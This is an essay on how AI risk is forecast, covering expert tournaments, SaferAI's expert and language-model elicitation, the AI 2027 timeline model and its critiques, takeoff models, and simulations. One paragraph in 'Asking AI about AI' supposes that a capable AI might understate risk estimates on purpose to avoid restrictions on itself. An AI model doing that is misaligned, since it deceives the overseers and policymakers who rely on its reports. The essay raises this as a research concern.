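The Forecasting Research Institute tried to combine subject knowledge and forecasting skill in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part over four months in 2022. About half were experts on particular risks, and the rest were superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier questions, mostly about politics and economics. Participants forecast alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The organisers paid prizes for accuracy and for persuasive reasoning. Because forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes, they also rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would forecast.

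In a forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* recounts that the organisers had hoped for consensus estimates, but the two groups were almost as far apart after months of argument as before.

Both groups may have been biased. People who already fear AI are more likely to become experts on its dangers, while superforecasters earned their reputations on questions where dramatic change is rare.

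In a follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together to find out why. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. They looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

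The groups were much closer on whether AI would do humanity severe harm, such as a collapse in population or wellbeing, over the next thousand years. The sceptics put the chance at 30% and the concerned group put it at 40%. A good part of their disagreement therefore seems to be about how soon things could go badly wrong.

### Who was right about the short run?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. On the AI questions, the experts had been too cautious and the superforecasters more so. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group assigned to what actually happened:

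| What AI systems achieved | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

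The four results share one cause, faster progress in language models, so they are not independent tests. Multiplying their ratios would give about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress, but that overstates the evidence. It is closer to a single surprise, which favours their view by a factor of perhaps two to four.

Across all 38 questions, the experts' advantage disappeared and the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both had expected too much of green technology, for instance. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Institute explains that many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. A rule that always predicts no catastrophe will score well on questions about unlikely events until a catastrophe happens, so a good record on them is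 weak evidence that a forecaster can judge rare disasters.

Later forecasts of AI progress have had mixed results. The Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, whose median forecast for the best score on one hard coding benchmark was 14%. A model scored 33%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that median forecasts were right or fairly close for four benchmarks but 20 percentage points too low for Cybench, one of the two benchmarks in SaferAI's cyberattack models. Based on the reasons some respondents gave, Epoch suspects that they neglected existing trends and overestimated AI companies' reluctance to publish high scores on a hacking test.

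### From missed benchmarks to catastrophe

A forecaster who underestimated AI progress has not necessarily underestimated the danger. The chance of extinction by 2100 is roughly the chance that extremely capable AI arrives by then, multiplied by the chance that it kills everyone if it does. Consider two sceptics who both give 0.4%:

| | Chance that such AI arrives by 2100 | Chance of extinction if it does | Total | Total if such AI is certain to arrive |
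| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptic about danger | 50% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Sceptic about progress | 10% | 4% | 0.4% | 4% |

Rapid progress on benchmarks should make the second sceptic far more worried. It has much less effect on the first, though it could still matter indirectly, for example by leaving less time for safety research. To know how much a missed forecast matters, we need to know how each forecaster reached the total.

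Consistent with this, the Institute found correlations close to zero between tournament participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk. This gives little reason to dismiss either side as less accurate forecasters. But it is not strong evidence that forecasting skill is irrelevant to long-term risk, because there were only 38 questions and only some were about AI.

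The Institute avoided part of the problem in a 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, by asking about the link directly. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Over ten years, these figures correspond to a 3% and a 14% chance of at least one such epidemic.

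Most participants expected AI to need until at least 2030 to match the virologists, but tests in 2025 indicated that OpenAI's o3 model already could. The experts had said in advance how this capability would affect the risk of catastrophe, so any expert who stands by both answers should now give a higher estimate of today's risk. The experts also thought that safeguards in AI systems, combined with mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, could bring the annual risk back down to about 0.4%.

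However, nobody has checked the connection between test results and real-world harm. Passing a written test is very different from making a pathogen, and the fivefold increase is still a judgement. The same applies to SaferAI's models, which estimate what attackers could do once AI reaches a given level. The experts who underestimated Cybench scores were wrong about when AI would reach such a level. If scores rise faster than expected, the dangerous rows of SaferAI's models apply sooner, but the numbers in those rows don't change.

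### What happened when SaferAI asked experts

SaferAI began with a pilot study of a single step, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). Experts estimated the probability that attackers could develop working malware, given that the attackers had a 25% chance without AI and that their AI system could solve Cybench tasks up to a stated difficulty. Two panels answered the same questions, which made it possible to see how far they disagreed. Both expected more success with more capable AI, but Lorenz and Fritz calculate that the panels' averages differed by 16.6 percentage points.

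For the later ransomware model, Murray and colleagues approached 43 security specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make 50 best guesses, covering ten quantities at five levels of AI capability, and give a range and a written reason for each guess. A second round followed a discussion led by superforecasters. Some of the answers suggest inattention or fatigue. One expert estimated a quantity at a third of its baseline value without AI, apparently overlooking the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of capability.

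Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts were less certain when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, they correlated the distance from the group's average with the width of the stated range. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts were not noticeably less certain when they were far from the average. These experts may have been overconfident, or they may have known something the others didn't, and only testing them on questions with known answers can show which.

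SaferAI's experts did some simple calibration exercises, but its simulation gives all nine equal weight. Cooke's method, which weights experts by their performance on seed questions, would be easier to apply here than to estimates of human extinction, since analysts could base the questions on crime statistics that are about to be published. It would not make the sample more representative, and with nine volunteers the result may depend heavily on who had time to take part.

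### Language models as simulated experts

Researchers try language models mainly because few experts are willing to take part. SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for eight of its nine scenarios. On the one scenario that humans also estimated, Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower than the humans'.

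Otter Quarks and colleagues at SaferAI had tested the method beforehand, and Murray and colleagues summarise four checks from that work. The language model could identify the harder Cybench tasks from their descriptions, and it estimated that more capable AI would help attackers more. Its estimates moved in the right direction when the attackers became more skilled or the defences stronger. It also closely followed the trend and reasoning of one of two groups of human experts, but not the other.

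These are mainly tests of coherence, and an estimator can pass them even if all its estimates are wrong by a factor of ten. The estimates were not fully coherent either. In the full ransomware model, the simulated experts sometimes expected less help from an AI system that could do a harder task, even though their instructions said it could also do all the easier ones. Murray and colleagues suggest that the simulated experts may have been responding to how relevant each task was, or that their own ranking of the tasks by difficulty was wrong.

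Lorenz and Fritz went further by including questions with known answers. (Fritz also co-wrote SaferAI's ransomware study.) They hid one AI system's score on a cybersecurity benchmark, showed a panel of simulated experts the other systems' scores, and asked the panel to estimate the missing one. On three benchmarks, panels run on two leading models were wrong by about 5 or 6 percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the other systems' scores would have been wrong by 12 to 20 points. The panels' advantage largely disappeared when Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the AI systems and the benchmark, so the estimates depended on relevant information.

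The correlations between estimates and true scores ranged from 0.91 to 0.98, but the one for BountyBench is inflated. BountyBench has three types of task, and AI systems do much better on some types than on others, so any estimator that accounts for this will get a high correlation overall. Within a single type of task, the correlation was about 0.71.

The panels' uncertainty estimates were also less reliable. The simulated experts' plausible ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating these ranges as calibrated intervals, and this seriously limits their use in risk models that need a range for every input.

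Giving one model five personalities does little to produce independent opinions. On the ransomware questions, simulated experts running on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and by 0.5 after exchanging views. The same personality running on two different models still differed by 4.4 points. Agreement among five simulated experts running on one model therefore mostly reflects the model they share.

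An ambiguous question is much easier to fix and ask again with simulated experts than with nine busy specialists. Both simulated panels gave oddly low figures for ransom payments. The briefing listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and a typical payment of $550,000. Lorenz and Fritz read the written reasoning and found that most of the simulated experts had multiplied the two to get $165,000, when the question was about the size of a payment that a victim does make. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, one panel came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI capability.

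Agreement with human estimates is a weak test of a language model when the humans disagree with each other. On the pilot study's malware questions, one language model's estimates were within 5 percentage points of the first human panel's, closer than the second human panel's were. For the most capable AI system, the average estimates of the human and simulated panels ranged from 38% to 82%, so at least some of them must be badly wrong, though nobody knows which.

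Research outside AI risk points to similar limits. Jackson and colleagues describe AutoElicit, a method by Alexander Capstick and colleagues that uses a language model to supply starting estimates for a statistical model and then corrects them with data. Capstick and colleagues tested it on tasks with right answers, such as classifying patients. David Selby and colleagues found that language models can supply informative starting estimates, but that these vary between models. They also found that the estimates favour subjects the training data cover well, which almost by definition leaves out AI-assisted attacks that have never happened.

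### Asking AI about AI

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimates how much AI helps criminals, it is judging systems much like itself, which Jackson and colleagues call circular. Part of the problem is that a language model learns about AI risk from the same reports and arguments that human experts read and write, so its agreement with them is not independent confirmation. If developers and commentators have all overlooked some way of misusing AI, the model will probably overlook it too.

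A more capable system might also deliberately give a low estimate if it recognised that a high one would lead to restrictions on systems like itself. SaferAI's simulated experts predicted a smaller increase in risk than the human experts, but this is very weak evidence that they answered strategically, because ordinary caution about large numbers would have the same effect. The concern is more serious for future estimates of loss of control, because the risk model would depend on the honesty of the kind of system whose honesty is in doubt.

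Because human experts are scarce, Jackson and colleagues do not want to rule out simulated ones, but they call for human oversight and more validation. They add that policymakers may distrust simulated experts' estimates even when they are accurate. Using models from several developers would expose some errors, and Lorenz and Fritz found that disagreement between models was a better sign of uncertainty than disagreement within a panel. But models trained on much the same text can make the same mistake. Independent measurements, such as experiments that time people completing an attack step with and without AI, would be a stronger check on both simulated and human experts.

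## Simulating AI progress and simulating its actors

The best-known simulation of AI progress is based on one measured trend and its builders' estimates of almost everything else. They published the code, so outsiders could rerun it, and two outsiders found problems that moved its central forecast back by more than two years.

### Doubling until AI can code

The simulation supports *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a small forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. In the story, AI systems take over coding at a leading company in early 2027 and become much better than the best humans at every mental task within about a year. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, explains in the podcast interview AXRP's *50* (2026) that the forecasts of AI progress came late in the project, when moving the story to a different year would have taken a lot of work. He says the forecasts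 helped space out some milestones but served mainly to explain the team's reasoning.

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimate when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder", a system that finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of the system for every research engineer it employs, using 5% of its computing power.

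Their simpler method uses time horizons, which the research organisation METR measures. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best system METR had tested by then, the horizon at 80% success was 15 minutes. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate how long this figure will take to double its way up to the level of a superhuman coder. Their inputs are below, with 80% ranges in brackets:

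| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Time for the first doubling | 4.5 months (2.5–9) | 4.5 months (2.5–9) |
| Horizon needed for a superhuman coder | 10 years (1 month–1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours–2 years) |
| Chance that every doubling takes equally long | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 45% | 40% |
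| Chance that each doubling takes 10% more time | 10% | 10% |
| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5–30) | 4 months (0.5–30) |

METR's data gave a doubling time of about seven months for the whole period since 2019 but three and a half months since the start of 2024, and 4.5 months is a compromise. The two thresholds differ by a factor of 80. Lifland thinks a superhuman coder must handle real projects that take top engineers six months. He translates this into ten years on METR's scale because METR used different tasks and timed different people.

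The program runs a Monte Carlo simulation, picking one of the three growth patterns for each run. It also assumes that better AI speeds up AI research, so later doublings take less calendar time under every pattern. The median date was 2027 with either forecaster's inputs, and Lifland's 80% interval ran from 2025 to 2039. After allowing for things the model left out, Lifland's own median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028. According to Schwarz, in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, a forecasting company that contributed to the study had an even later median of 2033.

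### Infinity after 45 months

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Its main target is the pattern in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6, so the time for n doublings is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n)/(1 − 0.9) months.

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 45 months, and the time horizon becomes infinite in December 2028. The starting horizon does not appear in the formula. One reader tested this by starting the simulation with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026.

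The curve's shape also makes the threshold matter much less. Here is the time needed to reach each threshold, counting a working year as 2,000 hours and leaving out the research speed-up and the other adjustments:

| Start and threshold | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes to 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes to 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
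| 15 nanoseconds to 1.5 months | 206 months | Just under 45 months |

A forecast can still be useful if its formula reaches infinity, and titotal accepts that such a curve could be a fair approximation for a short period. Lifland and his co-authors also have a good answer to the nanosecond test. They argue that the difficulty of a doubling depends on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. Extending their curve back to a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds gives a first doubling of about 16 years, and the curve then reaches infinity after about 163 years.

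The forecast therefore depends heavily on the 10%. It reaches infinity after 90 months with 5% and after 30 months with 15%. The original model fixed this number, although it drew most of the others from wide ranges. Lifland added a range in an update the following month.

Past data can't settle the matter, because METR had measured only 11 systems. To show this, titotal drew six curves that arguably fit the measurements, if one accepts plausible excuses for ignoring some of the points:

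| Pattern | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| The *AI 2027* curve with Jurkovic's inputs and research speed-up | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Steady doubling at the 2024–25 pace | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gentle acceleration, fitted to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Steady doubling at METR's long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
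| Growth that levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

The forecasters' 2026 updates still put full automation of coding in the future, so the two fastest curves appear to be wrong about at least one date. The other curves differ by years on when the next steps happen.

### The case for acceleration

Lifland and his co-authors now think they should have given faster-than-exponential growth a probability above 45%, for two main reasons.

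One argument concerns the curve's end point. METR defines the length of a task by how long it takes humans. An AI system that beat human coders at tasks of every length would have no longest task, so its horizon would be infinite. If developers can build such a system with finite computing power and research, the curve must eventually rise faster than any exponential. The original forecast mentioned this argument but did not endorse it, because METR scores systems on how often they succeed, not on whether they beat humans. A system could outperform people at every length and still succeed less often as tasks get longer.

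The other reason is that the skills needed for very long tasks carry over from one project to another. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, which has to be learned piece by piece, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks would mostly take better planning and error correction. The original forecast included a guess that going from a week to a year might be half as hard as going from an hour to a week. Each step is about six doublings, so the guess matches the 10% rule. But titotal doubts the guess. An amateur can often finish a week-long job by following tutorials, while a year-long one takes experience, and AI systems have far fewer examples of long projects to learn from.

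The argument from infinite horizons is persuasive about the curve's eventual direction, but it doesn't establish when the curve bends. Lifland intuitively expects substantial acceleration to begin with tasks lasting weeks or months, and he concedes that a formula that applies it from 15 minutes onwards is too aggressive at short horizons. He tried several alternatives, found none that was as simple and fitted his intuitions better, and kept the formula with a reduction of about 8%.

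### What outside review changed

The most consequential mistake was in the research speed-up. Lifland estimated that AI made research 1.1 times as fast at the start and would make it 8.5 times as fast once a superhuman coder existed. Between those points, he meant the extra speed to grow by a constant percentage, from 0.1 to 7.5, but the code applied the constant percentage to the whole multiplier. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the program therefore used a speed-up of 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87. Correcting this alone moved the median back by about nine months.

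titotal exposed the problem with a backcast, running the equations backwards from 2025. The multiplier for 2022 came out at about 0.6, as if AI tools had slowed research down by 40%. Jurkovic's own estimate was that the tools had made one part of research 3% to 30% faster. The backcast also fitted METR's past measurements badly. With the error corrected, the accelerating curve matches those measurements much better, though the steady-doubling curve matches the earliest ones worse. Lifland and his co-authors attribute the good match partly to luck. They say they would have found the bug if they had run a backcast before publication.

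The second forecasting method had a different weakness. It fits a curve to AI systems' scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, to predict when they will match the best humans, whose score Lifland and Jurkovic put at about 1.5. But data from the early part of an S-shaped curve are a poor guide to where it will level off, so the forecasters assumed a ceiling of about 2. They reported that the exact ceiling made little difference, but they tried only values from 1.75 to 2.25, and with a ceiling of 1.4 the curve would never reach 1.5.

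The program used date ranges that the forecasters had chosen themselves, not the fitted curve. Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031, much wider than the curve's. He defends adjusting a fitted trend by judgement, which is reasonable when the data are this thin. Still, readers could easily have mistaken the curve for the source of the forecast. The forecasters have since clarified the text and dropped RE-Bench from their later model.

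A graph on the *AI 2027* website caused a related confusion. It showed past time horizons with a curve rising steeply through 2027, and two of the scenario's writers pointed out that OpenAI's newest models had landed on the curve. That match could not test the simulation, because the simulation had not produced the curve. The graph's caption described doublings that were each 15% easier than the last, whereas the simulation used 10%, and Lifland's team later found a coding error in the graph. They reply, perhaps correctly, that the simulation's typical path was lower in 2025, so a proper comparison would have favoured fast progress even more.

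The team paid titotal and another reviewer, Peter Johnson, $500 each. Correcting all the problems they raised, and a few smaller ones the team had found itself, moved the median of the time-horizon method with Lifland's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The team's conclusion that 2027 was a serious possibility still holds, but a company or ministry that needed to know whether a superhuman coder was more likely than not by then would have got the wrong answer from the original forecast.

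### New equations, new dates

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both methods with a single model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which divides progress into three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding. In the second, its "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them, improves until it matches that of the best human researchers. In the third, AI systems improve themselves without human help.

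The new model forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. Most of the change reflected structural uncertainty, because it came from a different treatment of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. New evidence about AI accounted for less. Lifland then allowed extra time for undiscovered mistakes, which moved his own median from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032. One reader of the interactive version assumed that horizons grow steadily instead of accelerating and got 2042.

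The first stage still depended on METR's time horizons, which are estimates. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 AI systems. In March 2026 METR corrected its analysis again, which lowered its estimates for recent systems by up to 20%.

On its own, a 20% cut in time horizons adds only about a third of a doubling, or six weeks if a doubling takes 4.5 months. But if only recent horizons fall, the trend also becomes flatter. A 40-fold rise over two years becomes a 32-fold rise, and the doubling time goes from 4.5 to 4.8 months. If horizons double steadily from 15 minutes to Lifland's ten-year threshold, the two effects together delay reaching it by about six months.

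The choice of tasks matters more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that AI systems' horizons are about 20 times as long on large, easily checked programming tasks as on METR's tasks. The author had expected them to be four times as long. A 20-fold difference equals more than four doublings, or about 19 months of progress at the same pace. A forecaster who switched to the easier tasks would also have to raise the threshold for a superhuman coder, and nobody knows by how much.

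### Three trends and a grade

The forecasts soon moved again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is slightly easier to reach than the superhuman coder. A company reaches it when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

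Later in 2026 the AI Futures Project added two alternatives to the time horizon, partly because it is unclear which horizon, if any, corresponds to an automated coder. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the forecasters prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI. In its simplest form, this method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a constant pace. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

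| Uplift today | Doubling time | Months until uplift reaches 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 5 months | 21 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 33 |
| 4 | 5 months | 13 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 15 |

The evidence does not narrow these inputs much. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR suspects this is too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff, the geometric mean of the answers was 4, up from a median of 1.25 among heavy users seven months earlier. Part of that rise may come from the change in method. Kokotajlo allows for staff exaggerating, and argues that a constant bias would not greatly affect the growth rate.

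All three methods gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project takes as a somewhat encouraging sign, but it is a fairly weak one. The same people chose the inputs for all three, and Lifland looked at the results of the simple uplift model before settling his inputs. Each method helps set how capable AI must be to automate coding, but all three rely on the same projections of computing power and research speed to determine when AI gets there, so an error in those projections would move all three dates together.

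The group has also graded *AI 2027* against events, and estimates that AI has progressed at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. If AI continues at 75% of that pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The scenario correctly predicted that early 2026 would be about automating coding, and its six-month gap between the leading American and Chinese systems was close to the seven months that one index implies. It wrongly predicted that China would have merged its AI projects under government direction by mid-2026. Its largest error was in how much public attention AI would receive.

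This is more self-examination than most forecasters attempt, but the graders are assessing their own work and had to choose what to count. They dropped some of the oldest predictions from the calculation and left out the computing budget of the largest Chinese company for lack of data. Their estimate of how much AI was speeding up research in 2025 has also fallen since they wrote the scenario, which lowers the grade on that measure. The period they can grade is also the easy part to predict, since existing trends mostly continued. A good grade up to mid-2026 is therefore reasonable evidence about the next year of AI progress, but very little evidence about the explosive growth the scenario describes after that.

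The latest forecasts also apply only if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, for example without a government slowdown. If a slowdown happens, nobody will be able to score them.

### After AI takes over research

Models of "takeoff" estimate how quickly AI improves once it does much of the research itself. They differ in what they treat as the driving force:

| Model | Starting point | What drives the feedback |
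| --- | --- | --- |
| Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model | Computing power needed to train human-level AI, estimated by comparison with the brain | AI automates a growing share of research tasks in software and hardware |
| Davidson and Houlden's model | AI that has already automated research | Software that gets the same performance from less computing power |
| AI Futures Model | Trends in coding ability | AI gets better at choosing and interpreting experiments |

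The AI Futures Project describes all three. An important input to Davidson's first model is the gap between AI that can do 20% of research tasks and AI that can do all of them. The gap is measured in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, crossing a 10,000-fold gap takes four years, or less once AI starts to speed up the work. Davidson's original settings put human-level AI in 2040. Computing power and software then improved faster than expected, and with updated inputs the same model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s, about a decade earlier. The AI Futures forecast, by contrast, had moved mainly because of new equations.

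Both later models address whether better software alone can keep accelerating progress when computing power stays fixed. In the AI Futures version, the answer depends on two parameters, β and m. Ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^β times as much research effort as the one before, but each doubling also makes AI 2^m times better at research. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(β − m) times as long as the last. With β at 1 and m at 1.2, each takes 13% less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings would again fit into a finite period if nothing else intervened. With β still at 1 and m at 0.8, each takes 15% more time, so progress slows.

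This is the economists' growth equation again, with φ equal to 1 + m − β. Lifland's settings give a 38% chance that m exceeds β. Davidson and Houlden use past gains in software efficiency to judge whether it does. The AI Futures forecasters think the quality of AI's research decisions is a more useful guide, and their model also allows computing power to grow during the takeoff. The two approaches could predict different takeoff speeds even if they started from the same assumptions about today's AI.

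The AI Futures team also changed its takeoff equations in 2026. In the earlier version, a new idea improved AI at once. In the current one, a company must train a system before it benefits from the idea, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. The model still leaves out automated hardware research, which would speed up the takeoff. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecasts that year, worries about the opposite error, that real research has delays no equation includes. He therefore gives a 25% chance that the takeoff from an automated coder to an AI that matches top experts at nearly everything must last at least six months.

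Researchers can measure parts of this before any takeoff. Lifland raised his estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves after seeing results from a then-unpublished evaluation by P-Zero Research. Such tests provide evidence about m, but they can't show whether m will stay the same once AI is better than every human researcher.

### Crises played by people

None of these equations models reactions such as a government panicking or a company deciding to wait. In tabletop exercises, people make such decisions while playing roles such as a national security adviser or the head of an AI company. A facilitator presents a crisis, and the players announce what they will do. The facilitator then decides what happens as a result and presents the next round.

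*AI 2027* lists wargames among the sources of its scenario and compares the project to American military exercises about an invasion of Taiwan. Nobody expects those exercises to predict a real war precisely, but they may leave officers less surprised by one. On that view, a game succeeds if players discover an option or a danger they had missed.

It is hard to estimate a probability from a simulation game. Suppose a group plays ten games about a dangerous AI system, and in eight of them the company keeps racing. Even if each game were an independent sample of how real leaders would behave, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between 44% and 97%. The games are unlikely to be that good a sample, because the same facilitator may run all ten, the players may have read the same scenarios, and they don't risk losing a real company if they slow down.

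Written scenarios have a similar problem with chance events. On AXRP, Lifland gives the example of a dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening in any month. A writer who always chooses the most likely next step will never include it, though the chance of at least one such event over three years is 67%. He suspects that *AI 2027* contains too few surprises. For the same reason, a facilitator who always picks the most plausible response will run games with too few dramatic events.

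*AI 2027* has a second ending in which the leading company slows down for a few months and probably makes its AI safe. The team also tried to write an ending that would go well if making AI safe took much longer, but every attempt needed international politics that seemed unrealistic to them. This failure is a good reason to study how a long pause could work, but it is poor evidence that one is impossible, because it only shows what a few people could imagine.

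### Crises played by language models

Researchers have used computers to simulate social actors for decades. In an agent-based model, each simulated person or firm follows rules, and the modeller watches what emerges when many of them interact. The economist Thomas Schelling used one to study segregated neighbourhoods. His simulated residents only mildly preferred neighbours of their own group, yet the neighbourhoods became strongly segregated. The model showed that segregation did not require strong prejudice, though it did not predict the future of any city. Anyone could change the preference and see when the segregation disappeared.

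Language models can now replace the rules that determine how simulated actors behave. A model playing a minister or manager takes a description of the situation and generates a decision, so modellers can represent behaviour they don't know how to reduce to a formula. Chen (2026), in *Human-Simulation Interaction*, argues that the modeller then no longer chooses the rules and can't easily trace a result back to an assumption. Users also tend to treat the simulation as an oracle, asking what a policy would do and judging whether the reply sounds plausible. Chen wants them to vary the conditions systematically and treat disagreement between runs as information.

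Language models may make such variety hard to get, because their training favours likely continuations. Lifland's missing surprises could then return in automated form.

Chen reports that distrust of these simulations is widely recognised and that most researchers respond by making the agents more realistic. For instance, Joon Sung Park and colleagues built agents from interviews with 1,000 people and checked whether each agent could predict its interviewee's survey answers. This tests the agents against data, but answering a survey like a particular person is very different from acting like a minister in an emergency. Chen's own proposal also needs testing. Chen offers no experiment in which exploratory use led to better decisions, and acknowledges that exploration can create false confidence too.

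*PolicySimEval* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI systems can do a policy modeller's job. It gave them 20 policy problems to model from start to finish and compared their answers with experts' solutions. The best system, which used the now outdated GPT-4o, scored 24.5%. The score measures how far the wording overlaps with the reference answer, so a good solution in different words would lose marks. Another measure is defined as an error, so lower values should be better, but Kang and colleagues treat the highest value as the best. Even a reliable score would not show whether simulated people behave like real ones.

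*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) simulates 300 firms that decide whether to adopt AI and whether to insure against the losses it causes. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, makes the firms' decisions over 300 simulated days. When insurance is available, 84% of firms end up using AI, compared with 75% when it is not, and the average number of bankruptcies per run falls from 4.3 to 1.3. These averages come from only three pairs of runs, so the bankruptcy result is based on 13 failures without insurance and 4 with it.

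Some of the inputs were measured. A real AI agent carried out 68,058 office tasks in an isolated environment, and the simulated firms' losses depend on how often it failed or broke the rules. But Yuan and colleagues had to choose how to convert those failures and violations into money.

The study's checks on the firms' behaviour vary widely in strength. One confirms that firms consider a limited number of AI suppliers, since every firm saw exactly three of the four. The program never shows a firm more than three, so this verifies the code but provides no evidence about real firms. Other checks look for behaviour that the theories behind the design predict, such as copying peers or staying with a familiar supplier. More usefully, the study compares the overall pattern of adoption with what researchers know about the spread of earlier technologies, and reruns the simulation with firms that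 follow fixed rules. However, many models can produce a realistic adoption curve, including ones in which insurance has no effect on bankruptcies.

The simulation's largest gap is in how it models insurance. Insured firms may become careless because someone else pays for their mistakes, and the firms most likely to suffer losses may be the most eager to buy insurance. The simulation holds both effects constant, so a regulator can't use it to find out whether compulsory AI insurance would make firms take more risks.

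## Testing a model when the catastrophe has not happened

A backcast exposed the main error in the *AI 2027* code because METR had past measurements to compare it with. Models of catastrophe have no past catastrophes to reproduce. Experts at the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper did not settle how much validation such a model needs, but they proposed partial checks. Modellers can study how the output responds to the inputs, compare models with different structures, test single components by experiment, and track which assumptions new evidence has overturned. Near misses also provide some evidence, and nuclear power's record is long enough to compare with old predictions.

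### Which inputs move the answer

Sensitivity analysis means varying a model's inputs or structure to see how much the output changes. If a large change in one input barely affects the output, an error in that input matters less, and researchers can concentrate on the others.

CovidSim shows how few inputs can dominate. It is an epidemic simulation from Imperial College London, and the UK government relied on it, in part, when it set policy in March and April 2020. The program represents individual people who meet at home, school, university and work, and it has 940 input parameters. Researchers who tested it later varied 60 of them in trial runs, kept 19 that mattered, and ran the program 3,000 times for each of two policy scenarios. For every input they calculated

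S_i = V_i / V,

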